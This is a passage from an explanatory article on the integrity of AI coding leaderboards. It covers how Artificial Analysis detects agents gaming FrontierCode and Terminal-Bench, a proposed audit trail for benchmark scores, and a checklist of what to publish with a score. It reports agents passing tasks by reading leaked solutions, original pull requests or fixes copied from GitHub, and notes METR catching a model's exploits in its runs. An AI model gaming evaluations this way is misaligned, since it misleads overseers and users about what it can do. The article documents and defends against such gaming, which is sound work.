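An agent with a corrected score of 60% and a gaming rate of 4% passed 64% of its attempts before the review. If the reviewers identified the gaming correctly, the agent would probably score between 60% and 64% in a rerun without gaming. On FrontierCode, a passing attempt scores between 70% and 100%, so a 4% gaming rate accounts for 2.8 to 4 percentage points.

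The two benchmarks have different checks, so Artificial Analysis advises against comparing their rates. On FrontierCode, a program searches each trajectory for signs such as access to the original pull request. Clear cases automatically score zero, and a judge model examines less certain ones, such as a download from a copy of the repository. On Terminal-Bench, a judge reads every passing trajectory along with the task, the tests and the reference solution. An agent keeps its pass if it searched for the solution, found nothing and then solved the task itself.

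Artificial Analysis publishes the full prompt for the Terminal-Bench judge, so outsiders can test it on trajectories that people have already labelled. But its methodology doesn't include error rates for either judge, and every false flag removes a legitimate pass from an agent's score.

In November, Artificial Analysis also adopted stricter grading programs for Terminal-Bench and applied them to output saved from earlier runs. Regrading saved output takes less computation than rerunning the agents, and it works when the fault was in the grader. It can't show what an agent would have done without a leaked solution.

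### The proposal for an audit trail

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted for publication in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail should record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluators did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should give a separate score for them. Most leaderboards publish much less than this about how they arrived at a score.

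When OpenAI withdrew from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, it published its overall findings but, as Ganhotra points out, not a label for each task. Someone with old results therefore can't recalculate the score on only the tasks that OpenAI considered sound.

Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It did not say what the tasks were or how it had checked them, and it gave no results for other companies' models.

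Human review would be a large part of the cost. The engineers who checked SWE-Bench Pro's flagged tasks for Dan and colleagues needed about two hours per task. A company launching a model can afford that, but a small academic group may not be able to. Scores on a cleaner subset are also less precise because it has fewer tasks.

Publishing a list of the unstated details that tests require could make it easier for later models to pass, because the list could end up in their training data. Artificial Analysis keeps its FrontierCode tasks private, and publishing full trajectories would reveal much of their content. Artificial Analysis could still disclose its methods and totals, or let an independent reviewer read the trajectories in confidence.

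An audit trail would probably have caught the leak behind IQuest-Coder-V1's first score before publication, because it would have included a check of the images for later commits. The same check would have found the commit history in SWE-Bench Pro. A list of unstated requirements would have included the function name `get_annotation`, which the Pylint tests required.

It would be less effective against gaming that depends on what an agent does during a run. An evaluator could truthfully report that the repository was clean even if agents with internet access copied fixes from GitHub. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits by looking for cheating in the runs. The trail therefore needs to cover the runs as well as the benchmark.

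### What to publish with a score

- The environment, including the model and its effort setting, the harness, the version of the benchmark and its images, and how much git history the agent could see. Epoch AI, for example, names the version of SWE-bench it used to build its images (2.1.0).
- Network access during the run and during grading, with any approved sites and any web search built into the harness.
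- The full prompt, including any rule about looking up solutions.
- The review method, including the definition of gaming, how many runs people and judge models read, the judges' instructions, and their error rates on runs that people have labelled.
- The raw and corrected scores, with the number of gamed passes and the treatment that produced the correction.
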